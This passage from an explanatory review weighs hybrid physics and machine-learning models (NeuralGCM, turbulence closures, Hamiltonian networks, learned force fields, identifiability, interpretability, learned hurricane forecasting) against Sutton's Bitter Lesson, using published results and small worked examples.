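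In 732 forecasts for 2020, a year outside the training data, the finest-grid version of NeuralGCM and GraphCast, a network with no built-in equations, had the lowest errors for the first one to three days. A version of NeuralGCM that produces many possible forecasts had lower errors than the European weather centre's physics-based system for almost all variables up to 15 days ahead. The built-in solver also seems to have helped with physical consistency. NeuralGCM kept a more accurate balance between pressure and wind than GraphCast did, and unlike GraphCast's, its errors didn't grow as the forecast year moved further from the training years.

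Long runs are less stable. Kochkov and colleagues gave the model the observed sea temperatures and let it run freely. Of 37 two-year runs, 35 stayed stable, but only 22 of 37 forty-year runs did, on a coarser grid. The successful runs reproduced the observed global warming trend, though the sea temperatures already contain much of that trend. One run produced 83 tropical cyclones in a year for which ERA5 has 86. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) reports that a forty-year run also matched the spread of temperatures in one region, although its hot extremes were slightly too cold.

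### A warmer ocean

Kochkov's group also warmed the sea everywhere by a fixed amount. At 1 or 2 degrees, NeuralGCM showed some of the changes climate scientists expect, but at 4 degrees it departed from those expectations and drifted. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a newer version and several runs for each case. The table gives the response per degree of sea warming in 36-year simulations.

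| Model and sea warming | Air near the surface (degrees) | Rain and snow (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, 4 degrees | 1.05 | 3.44 |
| NeuralGCM, 2 degrees | 0.97 | 4.20 |
| NeuralGCM, 4 degrees | 0.75 | 4.08 |

The responses are comparable for rain but not always for air temperature, although Chen and colleagues call both comparable. When the sea warms by 4 degrees, the air warms by 4.2 degrees in the physics-based models but by only 3.0 in NeuralGCM, well outside the spread among the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker warming to NeuralGCM's lack of a proper land surface. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same limitation applies at 2 degrees of sea warming, where the response is nearly right. Sea temperatures in most places rarely vary by more than 2 degrees from year to year, so 4 degrees of warming may be outside the range of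 the network's training data.

The errors were larger higher up. NeuralGCM's pattern of warming with height and latitude correlated with that of the physics-based models at 0.62 in the lower atmosphere, and at 0.39 once the comparison included the layers above. NeuralGCM cooled the upper layers over the tropics far too much. In the real record these layers did cool while the sea warmed, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and damage to the ozone layer. The network received neither as an input, so it apparently learned to cool the upper air whenever the sea is warm. The error then spread to the fixed physics. Given the wrong temperature differences, the solver moved the southern jet stream towards the equator by 0.64 degrees of latitude per degree of warming, whereas the physics-based models move it 0.38 degrees towards the pole.

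Nobody has measured a world with seas 4 degrees warmer, so these comparisons are between models, and the physics-based ones have known faults. NeuralGCM did well on phenomena that people have observed. Its simulation of how El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, changes rainfall elsewhere had a correlation of 0.91 with observations, compared with an average of 0.84 for the physics-based models. It also followed 526 North Pacific storms closely for two days, but by the third day it made them 50 to 63% too large and strong.

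NeuralGCM's solver doesn't guarantee an advantage over a model without one. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2*, compared how well NeuralGCM and ACE2, a network that learned the whole atmosphere from data, reproduced observed temperature trends from 1981 to 2014. ACE2 reproduced the trends in the lower atmosphere best, while NeuralGCM warmed the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes too much. Both underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the southwestern United States, where the physics-based models did better. Of the two, only NeuralGCM matched the trend in extreme heat over the Midwest.

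The group found ACE2's lead surprising, but the models differed in more than their built-in physics. ACE2 received the carbon dioxide level as an input and used a finer horizontal grid. ACE2 had also trained on most of the years in the test, and NeuralGCM on all of them, so the test is weak evidence about which model would do better in a climate that neither has seen.

### Turbulence: an exact equation that magnifies errors

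Averaging the equations of fluid motion over time gives an exact balance for the average flow, with an extra flux of momentum like the extra heat flux in the room of rising and sinking air. Engineers call this flux the Reynolds stress and the rule for calculating it a closure. The traditional closure treats the flux as extra friction, equal to an "eddy viscosity" times the gradient of the average velocity. A learned closure replaces this rule with a network and keeps the averaged balance unchanged. Ling, Kurzawski and Templeton (2016), in *Reynolds averaged turbulence modelling using deep neural networks with embedded invariance*, gave a network the local velocity gradients in a form that made its answer independent of the observer's orientation. The network improved predictions of flow in a square duct and over a wavy wall.

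Closures like this often fail on kinds of flow that were absent from training, and flow through a channel shows one reason. If both walls are smooth, the average velocity peaks in the middle, where its gradient and the Reynolds stress are both zero. If one wall is rough, the peak moves towards the smooth wall. Kemal Hanjalić and Brian Launder found in 1972 that the stress at this shifted peak is not zero, although the gradient still is. A network that receives only local gradients therefore gets the same input at both peaks, even though the correct stress differs. More data of the same sort wouldn't help, because the missing information lies elsewhere in the flow.

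The exact balance can also make a small error much larger. Suppose the total friction at some point in a channel must be 100 units, of which the Reynolds stress supplies 99 and ordinary viscosity 1. If a network predicts a Reynolds stress of 98, viscosity must supply 2, so the velocity gradient must double. A 1% error in the learned part becomes a 100% error in the gradient. If the network instead learns the eddy viscosity, with the same balance and data, a 1% error changes the gradient by only about 1%, because both kinds of friction then grow with the gradient.

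Shared tests for turbulence closures exist, though they are less settled than those for rivers or weather. *A curated dataset for data-driven turbulence modelling* (McConkey, Yee and Lien, 2021) gives researchers common training data. For a symposium in 2022, NASA asked modellers to run one unchanged closure on several standard flows, including a flat plate, a jet and a hump behind which the flow separates from the wall. This is sensible because a network that learns to correct separated flow can easily worsen predictions for the flat plate, which traditional closures already predict well.

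### Is energy conservation what helps?

A Hamiltonian neural network learns a single function H of position q and momentum p, meant to represent the energy, and computes the motion from it:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

This is again the form dx/dt = S(x)∇I(x), with S fixed in advance and H in place of I, so the learned energy stays constant. These networks predict the motion of pendulums and planets much better than an ordinary network that learns the rates of change directly, and for some time conservation seemed the obvious reason.

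In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) attributed the networks' better generalisation to two features other than built-in energy conservation. The networks model acceleration directly, and they avoid coordinates that make the motion look more complicated than it is. Models with these features but without built-in conservation did as well or better on systems that conserve energy, and much better on systems that don't.

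Modelling acceleration helps because half of the problem needs no learning. A pendulum's state is its angle and its angular velocity. An ordinary network has to learn how fast each changes, even though the angle's rate of change is the angular velocity by definition. A second-order model builds this in and learns only the acceleration. The orbit experiments fit this explanation. Liu's transformer came to represent the force of gravity when it received two past positions, just enough to determine a velocity, without being constrained to conserve energy.

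Fixing too much of the physics can do harm. For example, a basic Hamiltonian network can't represent a pendulum that loses energy to friction. Hoedt's group treated energy as the conserved quantity in their MC-LSTM, with one cell for kinetic energy, another for potential energy, and an outlet for energy lost to friction. Over 120 simulated pendulums, its average squared error was 0.01, against 0.07 for an ordinary LSTM. Without friction, it did about as well as a Hamiltonian network, despite its weaker built-in assumption.

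### Atoms that heat themselves

Chemists have a strong reason to keep energy conservation, because they use networks to predict the forces on atoms and then move the atoms over millions of steps. The traditional design predicts an energy and differentiates it to get the forces, as the constitutive networks for rubber do. Some newer models predict the forces directly, which takes less computation, and they can score well on tests of force accuracy.

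A force benchmark would give the same score to two errors that affect energy very differently. Suppose a particle of mass 1 circles at distance 1 from a centre that pulls it with a force equal to the distance. Its speed is 1 and its total energy is ½ + ½ = 1. If the learned force has a 1% error that always points along the direction of motion, the error does work of 0.01 × 2π ≈ 0.063 on each turn, so the energy grows by about 6% a turn and doubles in about 11 turns. If the 1% error instead makes the pull towards the centre slightly too strong, the force still derives from a potential energy, so total energy is conserved. The particle keeps circling about 0.5% too fast.

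Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, in *The dark side of the forces* (2025), tested models that predict forces directly. Several kinds of simulation became unstable, and searches for the most stable arrangement of atoms no longer had a well-defined end point. They also found that networks learn energy conservation from data much less readily than they learn that forces rotate with the molecule. They recommend combining direct force predictions, which save time, with an energy-conserving model that keeps the simulation correct.

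This is consistent with Gruver's result. Pendulums and robots lose energy to friction, and models of them are usually tested on short stretches of motion. An isolated group of atoms conserves its energy exactly, and a simulation of it runs for so many steps that a tiny, steady drift in energy determines the outcome.

### True enough for the amount of data

Both the truth of a constraint and the amount of data matter, and a simple case shows how they trade off. Suppose sensors measure the flow into and out of a pipe n times each, with random errors of typical size σ, and the pipe has an unnoticed leak L. Someone who estimates the inflow from its own readings gets an average squared error of σ²/n. Someone who assumes that inflow and outflow are equal can average all 2n readings, which halves the random error but shifts the estimate by L/2. The squared error is then σ²/(2n) + L²/4. The false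 assumption gives the better estimate as long as

n < 2σ²/L².

With σ = 3 and L = 1, the built-in structure improves generalisation for up to 17 readings and harms it from 19 on. If there is no leak, the structure always helps.

The river results look much like this. The LSTM and the MC-LSTM each learned from hundreds of basins at once, and with that much data even a slightly wrong water balance reduces accuracy. Hydrologists who train models on a single basin have sometimes found that the water balance helps. In the list-adding task the constraint was exact, so it could not have reduced accuracy however much data there was.

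A large dataset can still leave out the conditions that matter. NeuralGCM was trained on decades of global weather, but none of it came from a world with an ocean 4 degrees warmer. MEEC-Net had only 100 training examples but did well on new shapes, where the inputs to its local law resembled those in its training data. Such a resemblance isn't enough if the law leaves out an input it needs, such as carbon dioxide for the upper air or the far wall for a turbulent channel.

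Even when a hybrid predicts well, the physics may not be the reason. An easy way to check, based on the Nonsense model, is to build the same hybrid around a structure known to be wrong, train it on the same data, and compare the two. In five of the British basins that Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined closely, the hybrid with the plausible structure and the one in which water runs upwards predicted the river about equally well.

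## Whether the learned part stays interpretable

A hybrid model with the wrong structure can still forecast a river well, so anyone who wants to understand the river has to examine the learned part.

The learned part of a hybrid model is easier to interpret than an ordinary network because it has a fixed role in the model. The inputs and output of MEEC-Net's flux law K are physical quantities with units, so an engineer can plot K against the temperature gradient, add the fixed diffusion, read off a conductivity and compare it with a laboratory value for copper. A neural operator predicts the temperatures directly, so it has no such curve to plot.

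Shaffer and colleagues trained MEEC-Net on one solution of the advection–diffusion equation, then plotted the learned flux function with either the current or the gradient set to zero. Setting the current to zero should leave only the flux from high values to low, and setting the gradient to zero should leave only the flux carried by the current. The learned function had roughly the right form in both plots, although the group describes the match as qualitative.

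### Two laws, one set of readings

Such a plot can still show the wrong law if several laws fit the same data, as happened with the rubber laws that all matched one tension curve. Join three nodes at 100, 60 and 40 degrees in a loop, and compare two sets of conductances:

| Connection | Temperature drop | Conductance in law A | Flux in law A | Conductance in law B | Flux in law B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
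| From 1 to 2 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.625 | 25 |
| From 2 to 3 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| From 3 to 1 | −60 | 0.2 | −12 | 0.117 | −7 |

Law B adds 5 joules a second to the heat flow through every connection, in the same direction around the loop. Node 1 loses 20 + 12 = 32 joules a second under law A and 25 + 7 = 32 under law B. Node 2 passes on everything it receives, and node 3 gains 32 either way. Thermometers at the nodes and heat meters on the burner and the ice give the same readings for both laws.

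Turning up the burner doesn't distinguish the two laws. With the hot end at 160 degrees, under both laws the middle node is at 80 degrees and the burner must supply 64 joules a second. Heating the middle node instead does distinguish them. If both ends are at 40 degrees and a heater supplies 30 joules a second to the middle node, that node settles at 60 degrees under law A and at 56 under law B.

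Shaffer's group concede that the general point applies to MEEC-Net. A single solution determines the flux only up to divergence-free parts, which are flows that enter and leave every region in equal amounts. A connected network with N nodes and E connections has E − N + 1 independent flows of this kind, and a typical MEEC-Net cloud has roughly 3,000 or more of them.

MEEC-Net still recovered a usable law from one solution, probably because all the connections share that law. If the three connections in the loop are pieces of the same metal with known lengths and areas, a single conductivity has to fit all three fluxes, and it would no longer fit them if 5 were added to each.

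Sharing a law doesn't remove every ambiguity, though. Suppose a current carries a dissolved substance, and a model adds 7 to the concentration whenever it computes the amount carried, which creates an extra flux of 7 times the speed of the current. If as much of the current enters every region as leaves it, the same is true of the extra flux. With fixed boundary values, the error then doesn't affect the predicted concentrations for any shape or any direction of the current, but it does affect the predicted amount crossing a particular wall. K receives the speed as an input, so it could represent this wrong law as easily as the right one. Only a measurement of the flux itself would reveal the error.

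This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data determine a single value for a learned parameter or function. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, distinguish the constants in the known part of a hybrid from the function in the learned part. Either can be ambiguous because the data are too few or too noisy, or because of the model's form, in which case no amount of accurate data of the same kind would resolve the ambiguity. The loop is ambiguous because of its form. Loman and Baker found that replacing part of a known chemical reaction model with a neural network sometimes has "remarkably little impact" on identifiability.

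*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) identifies broad classes of hybrid models in which the data can't determine the unknown function, and proves that these models are equivalent to ones with no known equations.

### When the network does the work of the physics

Many hybrids have the form

prediction = known(x, θ) + learned(x),

where θ is a physical constant that the modeller wants to estimate. A flexible network can make up for a wrong θ. Take a spring that weakens as it stretches, so that at displacement v its acceleration is −v + v³. A modeller who knows only that springs pull back in proportion to the stretch writes −θv + g(v) and lets a network learn g. The true θ is 1. At v = 0.5, three versions of the model compare as follows:

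| θ | Known part | Learned part | Predicted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.125 | −0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

The versions agree at every other displacement too, as long as g(v) = (θ − 1)v + v³. They predict the same motion at all times, so testing their predictions can't show which θ is the spring's stiffness. In the last row, the model contains none of the known physics.

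Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, showed how badly this can distort a constant. Their model has an encoder, a network that estimates a pendulum's frequency ω and some unlabelled quantities from a recording of its motion. A decoder then regenerates the recording using the equation of a frictionless pendulum and further networks that supply friction and an outside push. They added penalties to the training error to keep the physics in use. One grows with the difference between the full model and a version with the decoder's networks switched off. Others train the encoder on artificial recordings generated from the physics alone, for which the true ω is known.

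| Model | Average error in the regenerated angle | Average error in ω |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Hybrid without penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 |

For scale, one of the test pendulums had an ω of about 2.15. The penalties cut the error in ω by more than three quarters and hardly affected the fit. But the physics-only model estimated ω just as well, so the networks improved the fit without improving the estimate. On a second problem, in which heat spreads while a current carries it, the penalties reduced the error in the diffusion coefficient from 0.258 to 0.0095 but made the fit slightly worse.

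Takeishi and Kalousis also changed ω in the trained models and kept the other quantities fixed, to see how the models predicted the same pendulum would move at a different frequency. The predictions of the hybrid with penalties were closer to the true motion. On Woodward's account of explanation, predicting the effect of such a change is a better test than the quality of the fit.

### A penalty can favour the wrong constant

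A simpler penalty, which Yuan Yin and colleagues introduced in 2021 in a method called APHYNITY, is the average squared output of the network. It seems a natural way to make the physics do as much as possible, but as much as possible can be too much. For the weakening spring, suppose the recorded displacements spread evenly between −1 and 1. Among all the versions that fit perfectly, the penalty selects the θ that minimises the average of ((θ − 1)v + v³)². Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

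θ − 1 = −(average of v⁴) / (average of v²) = −(1/5) / (1/3) = −0.6,

so θ = 0.4, less than half the true stiffness. Part of the cubic term looks like a straight line, and the penalty assigns that part to the physics.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) compares remedies on six test problems, including the spring. The penalty on the network's output left an error of 0.19 in the spring's stiffness. Takeishi's method, which doesn't need a penalty designed for each model, reduced the error to 0.013.

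The method looks for flat minima, which are settings of the network where the training error stays low even if the network's parameters change a little. The idea is that a wrong θ forces the network into a finely tuned compensation that small changes would ruin, whereas the right θ leaves it a simpler task. Each training step goes like this:

1. Find a small change to the network's parameters that raises the error as much as possible.
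2. At that worse point, compute how the error depends on θ and on the network's parameters.
3. Return to the original point and use the result of step 2 to adjust both.

Step 1 keeps θ fixed, because the data couldn't determine θ if the error didn't change with it. When Takeishi let step 1 change θ too, the error in a pendulum's frequency was ten times as large.

The table compares three ways of training on four of the other problems. The penalty is on the network's output when the two parts are simply added, and otherwise on the difference between that output and a physics-only model's. Each cell gives the error in the physical constant, then the prediction error. The units differ between rows.

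| Problem | No remedy | Penalty | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, from angles | 0.020; 0.091 | 0.0004; 0.43 | 0.0037; 0.082 |
| Pendulum, from images | 0.12; 9.1 | 0.12; 9.0 | 0.05; 9.6 |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.0009; 1.11 | 0.0001; 1.11 | 0.0003; 1.19 |
| Laboratory wind tunnel | 0.70; 53 | 0.04; 53 | 0.02; 51 |

Neither remedy was best in every case. With data on the pendulum's angles, the penalty gave the most accurate frequency but made the predictions nearly five times worse, probably because it also suppressed the friction that the network was meant to model. With images, where the network has to turn angles into pictures, the penalty made little difference and seeking flat minima worked better.

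The wind tunnel is the most instructive case because its data are real measurements. The prediction errors are almost the same in all three columns, while the error in the constant ranges from 0.02 to 0.70. That second error is measured against a reference value suggested by the tunnel's designers, since nobody knows the true one. Takeishi acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to find the correct constant without assumptions about how the data arose.

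### Estimates outside the training range

A hybrid can also use its physics correctly and still estimate a constant wrongly for an unfamiliar system. The pendulum's equation holds for any frequency, but the encoder that estimates the frequency is an ordinary network trained only on a limited range of frequencies. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, found that the estimates of two hybrid methods, APHYNITY and the one by Takeishi and Kalousis, failed outside that range.

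The proposed remedy, expert augmentation, starts from a trained hybrid. An expert chooses a wider range of plausible constants, and the hybrid generates artificial recordings for them. The encoder then trains further on these recordings, whose constants are known, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In some simulated tests, this reduced the prediction error about a hundredfold.

Wehenkel's group also used 21 videos of a real double pendulum. They trained on the last part of each run, after friction had slowed the arms, and tested on the faster first part. Augmentation made APHYNITY's estimates of the arms' starting speeds up to twice as accurate.

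This method won't correct the displacement of the physics, since the hybrid itself generates the artificial recordings. If the hybrid had estimated θ = 3 for the weakening spring, it would generate recordings labelled with the wrong stiffness, and the encoder would learn the same error. Wehenkel and colleagues accept that the learned part has to be right over the wider range, and that they can't guarantee this in general.

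### Newton's law from the planets

Even when the data determine a learned function, it may be a network with thousands of parameters. Its label identifies what it computes, and a plot shows its output for one or two inputs at a time, but neither gives a law that someone could write down and reason with. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) turned a learned function into a formula.

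They took the positions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013, and trained the model on the first 30 years. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a network computed a force from the displacement between them and a learned number for each body. The model applied this force to one body and its opposite to the other, following Newton's third law. It then added up the forces on each body and divided by that body's number to get the acceleration, so by Newton's second law the number is a mass. Total momentum stays constant whatever force the network computes, for the same reason that the three-node model conserved heat under a bad flux law.

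The group also assumed that the laws don't depend on position or direction, so they used only the displacements between bodies and rotated the whole solar system at random during training. They expressed distances and forces on logarithmic scales, which made the learning easier. They set the sun's mass to 1, because doubling every mass and every force would leave the accelerations unchanged. They gave the model no information about the other masses, the strength of gravity or how it varies with distance.

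The trained model's accelerations had an average squared relative error of about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 or 5%, and its simulated orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of the network's forces, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than a hundred million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's:

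force = G M₁M₂ / r².

The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the group replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses.

Some masses remained poorly determined, because a body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so their masses were hard to estimate. Lemos's group call such masses "unidentifiable".

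The same kind of symbolic search succeeded here but produced five unrelated formulas from the orbit transformer. One reason for the difference is that Lemos's network had to compute a force from two masses and a displacement, the inputs of Newton's formula. The data were also unusually clean. They came from NASA's ephemeris, a table of positions that astronomers calculate by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so the data already depended partly on the law that the group recovered.

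Lemos and colleagues also suggest that the formula, unlike the network, can model the motion of galaxies. The formula does give an answer at such distances, but data from the solar system can't show that the answer is right. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than Newton's law predicts from the visible matter, which is a main reason astronomers believe in dark matter.

### What "interpretable" should mean

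Lemos's group replaced their network with a short formula. Many researchers would call the resulting model interpretable, but Rowan and Doostan (2025) disagree in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*. They reviewed 16 works on finding equations from data and found three meanings of "interpretable": the equation is short, people can see how it behaves over a wide range of inputs, or people understand the physical mechanism behind it. All 16 works relied on shortness, and only two also referred to mechanism.

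Rowan and Doostan argue that mechanism is what matters in science. Suppose a search finds that a beam bends by u = aF − bF² under a force F. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening at large deflections, but only because both effects are already known. If F were hours of study and u a test score, the same formula would explain nothing. Kepler's laws are also short, but nobody knew why they held until Newton derived them about 70 years later.

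Rowan and Doostan call a learned model interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model that does. The stored energy of rubber qualifies even when a large network computes it, because we already know what stored energy is and how it produces stress. Basic principles can't be interpretable in this sense, because there is nothing deeper to derive them from. Rowan and Doostan therefore doubt that a program could discover something both interpretable and fundamentally new. Lemos's result fits this view. The learned function was recognisable as a force because the group had built in the laws that determine what a force does, and the group too maintains that no method can discover a theory without some prior assumptions.

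The definition is right about where a learned function gets its meaning, but it doesn't require the function to be correct. MEEC-Net's flux law would count as interpretable even before training. Law B would qualify as readily as law A, and a stiffness of 3 as readily as 1. A useful definition would also require that the data determine the function, or that someone has checked it against a separate measurement.

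Rowan and Doostan also undervalue short formulas for empirical relations. They think a short equation is valuable mainly because someone may later derive it from deeper principles, so they doubt that shortness has much value for a material law, which nobody expects to derive. But gravity was also an empirical relation in Lemos's model, and replacing the network with a short formula, which has few ways to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, cut the error in the masses from 9.1% to 1.6%.

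### Can science do without it?

Others question whether science should insist on interpretability at all. In *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) trained a physics-informed network on the flow of a very thin gas past a grid of cylinders, with soft constraints for the balance of mass and momentum. The network's weights, the numbers that multiply the signals between its layers, looked like random draws from a bell curve. A conventional solver on a regular grid would instead use matrices with most of their nonzero entries near the diagonal, because neighbouring points affect each other directly.

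Tucny and colleagues take this as a sign that simulation and deep learning are different ways to reach the same answer, only one of which involves insight. They suggest that the demand for explanation reflects how human brains work, and that for complex enough problems insight may become "a luxury we can no longer afford". They find this loss sad but not necessarily a problem, although they worry about the energy that ever larger networks consume.

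Their evidence is weak. It comes from a single network, and a histogram of weights shows how often each value occurs but not where. Shuffling the entries of the solver's matrix would break the solver without changing its histogram. If the trained weights were random, new weights drawn from the same bell curve would predict the flow equally well, which they surely wouldn't. Researchers who studied what networks compute, instead of how their weights are distributed, have found a force law in one network and addition on a circle in another.

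The network also represented the whole flow, so it had no separate material law to plot. Whether a model needs one depends on its purpose. An engineer who needs the drag on a cylinder can do without a separate law if the predictions pass tests under the conditions of use. But someone who wants to apply a measured viscosity to a different device needs the law, because the viscosity is what transfers between devices.

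The physics of this gas might make a readable law impossible to find. In a dense gas, the friction between neighbouring layers depends on how the velocity changes nearby, but in a thin gas, molecules travel so far between collisions that the friction also depends on conditions some distance away. A hybrid that learned the friction from the local velocity gradient would still produce a curve with named axes and proper units, but no law of that form describes the gas.

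## What general-purpose learners achieve without built-in physics

Hybrid models rest on the assumption that known physics is worth building in. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that in AI this kind of investment rarely pays off for long. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he found the same sequence again and again:

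1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program.
2. The program improves, and the researchers are pleased.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from a general method, either search or learning, that uses far more computation.

The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers design for the computers they have, and built-in knowledge is most useful when computation is scarce.

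Sutton mainly objects to building in "how we think we think", and a conservation law is not a theory of how people think. A chess player's rules of thumb are also rough, whereas the energy balance in a metal rod is exact. But Sutton explicitly includes simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries among the things to leave out. One of his own examples weakens his case, because he grants that modern vision networks keep certain invariances and convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image. MEEC-Net similarly applies one learned flux law to every connection.

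The usual reply to Sutton is that many sciences lack the data. The rules of Go are completely known, so a computer can play millions of games against itself and gain more experience with more computation. Nobody can do that with a river. A simulator can generate data, but somebody must first supply the equations, and it may be slow. The 25 simulations of an overheating battery rack took about 2.2 million hours of processor time. Cheaper computers will make such simulations easier to run, but they won't speed up the collection of real observations, such as flood records.

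### Hurricanes

Weather forecasters have decades of global records, so Sutton's argument should do well there. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 storms. Unlike NeuralGCM, it contains no equations of motion. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe how it makes a forecast:

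1. The model receives two snapshots of the global atmosphere, taken six hours apart. Each gives 84 weather variables on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart.
2. A neural network computes the atmosphere six hours later, along with the position, peak wind and size of every tropical cyclone.
3. The program feeds the new atmosphere back into the network and repeats step 2, up to 15 days ahead.
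4. It runs the whole forecast 50 times or more with small random changes to the network, which gives a range of possible storms.

For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's average error in position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, against 370 for the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble. That amounts to about 30 hours of extra warning. Three days ahead, its error in peak wind speed was 3.75 knots lower than that of HAFS, a physics-based model the US government built for hurricanes.

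The result for wind is more surprising. Meteorologists thought that a storm's strength depended on fine detail near its core, so HAFS calculates on a much finer grid. Alet's group conclude that coarse data contain more information about strength than anyone had recognised. A general-purpose learner used a regularity that specialists hadn't exploited, as Sutton would predict.

The model has also done well in live use. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Michael Lowry reported error figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through September 6, 2026. DeepMind's predicted tracks were up to 30% more accurate than the Hurricane Center's official ones at five days. On wind strength, the model was only about as accurate as the official forecasts,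 and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better. DeepMind's forecasts also changed more from one run to the next. The official forecasters trade some accuracy for consistency because evacuations are expensive to reverse.

This success still depends on physics. Weather centres make the training data by running a physics-based model and correcting it towards observations, and DeepMind's model needs a fresh analysis of this kind to start each forecast. Physics-based models also help with wind strength. At long lead times, the combination of models that the Hurricane Center uses was better than DeepMind's model alone. When Alet's group averaged their model with that combination, the result was better than the combination at all lead times up to five days.

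### Taking the strong storms out of the training data

A weather model's forecast record mostly covers storms like those in its training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the weather model FourCastNet on unfamiliar storms by removing strong storms from its training data and retraining it. A grey swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

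Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun's group removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the threshold for a Category 3 storm. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version after removing the same number of samples without strong storms. For two further versions, they removed the strong storms from just one ocean basin each. They trained five models on each dataset and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. In these data, the pressure in Category 5 storms falls below 970 hPa.

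| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the samples, none with strong storms | About the same |
| All storms of Category 3 to 5 | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Storms of Category 3 to 5 in one basin | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin, but less accurate than with all the data |

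The models trained without strong storms predicted everyday weather, weaker storms and even the tracks of the strongest storms as well as the other models did. But when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken, an error that an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed.

The training data contained low pressures outside the tropics, in storms that get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, but those storms didn't help the network. Strong tropical storms from another ocean helped, so the network had learned something about how such storms develop that applies in more than one ocean.

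Sun and colleagues also checked a balance that holds approximately in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is what keeps the air from falling inwards. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance. Forecasts from the models trained on all the data broke it too, even though they were fairly good, so this can't by itself explain why the other models failed to extrapolate.

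### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai. The highest total in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres, yet two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes these forecasts to translocation rather than extrapolation, arguing that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere, many of which brought at least as much rain.

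To test the idea, they trained GraphCast a little further on altered data, in which no similar storm outside Dubai brought more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. They left Dubai's own records unchanged. The new version still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres.

This is good evidence that the forecast depended on storms in other regions. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data contained dozens of moist, powerful storms with rainfall capped at 30 millimetres, and a network that applies one rule everywhere would learn that limit. Sun and colleagues also argue that GraphCast is unlikely to do well outside its training range because it falls short inside it. The five wettest storms of this type in the test years brought 90 to 100 millimetres, and GraphCast predicted only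 30 to 60, even though its training data included a storm with 126. But part of that shortfall comes from the smoothing that affects many learned forecasts, not from the rarity of such storms.

Translocation resembles what MEEC-Net does with a new shape. MEEC-Net has this ability by design, while GraphCast seems to have learned much of it from data, with some help from a network that also reuses the same weights everywhere.

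### Are learned models worse at breaking records?

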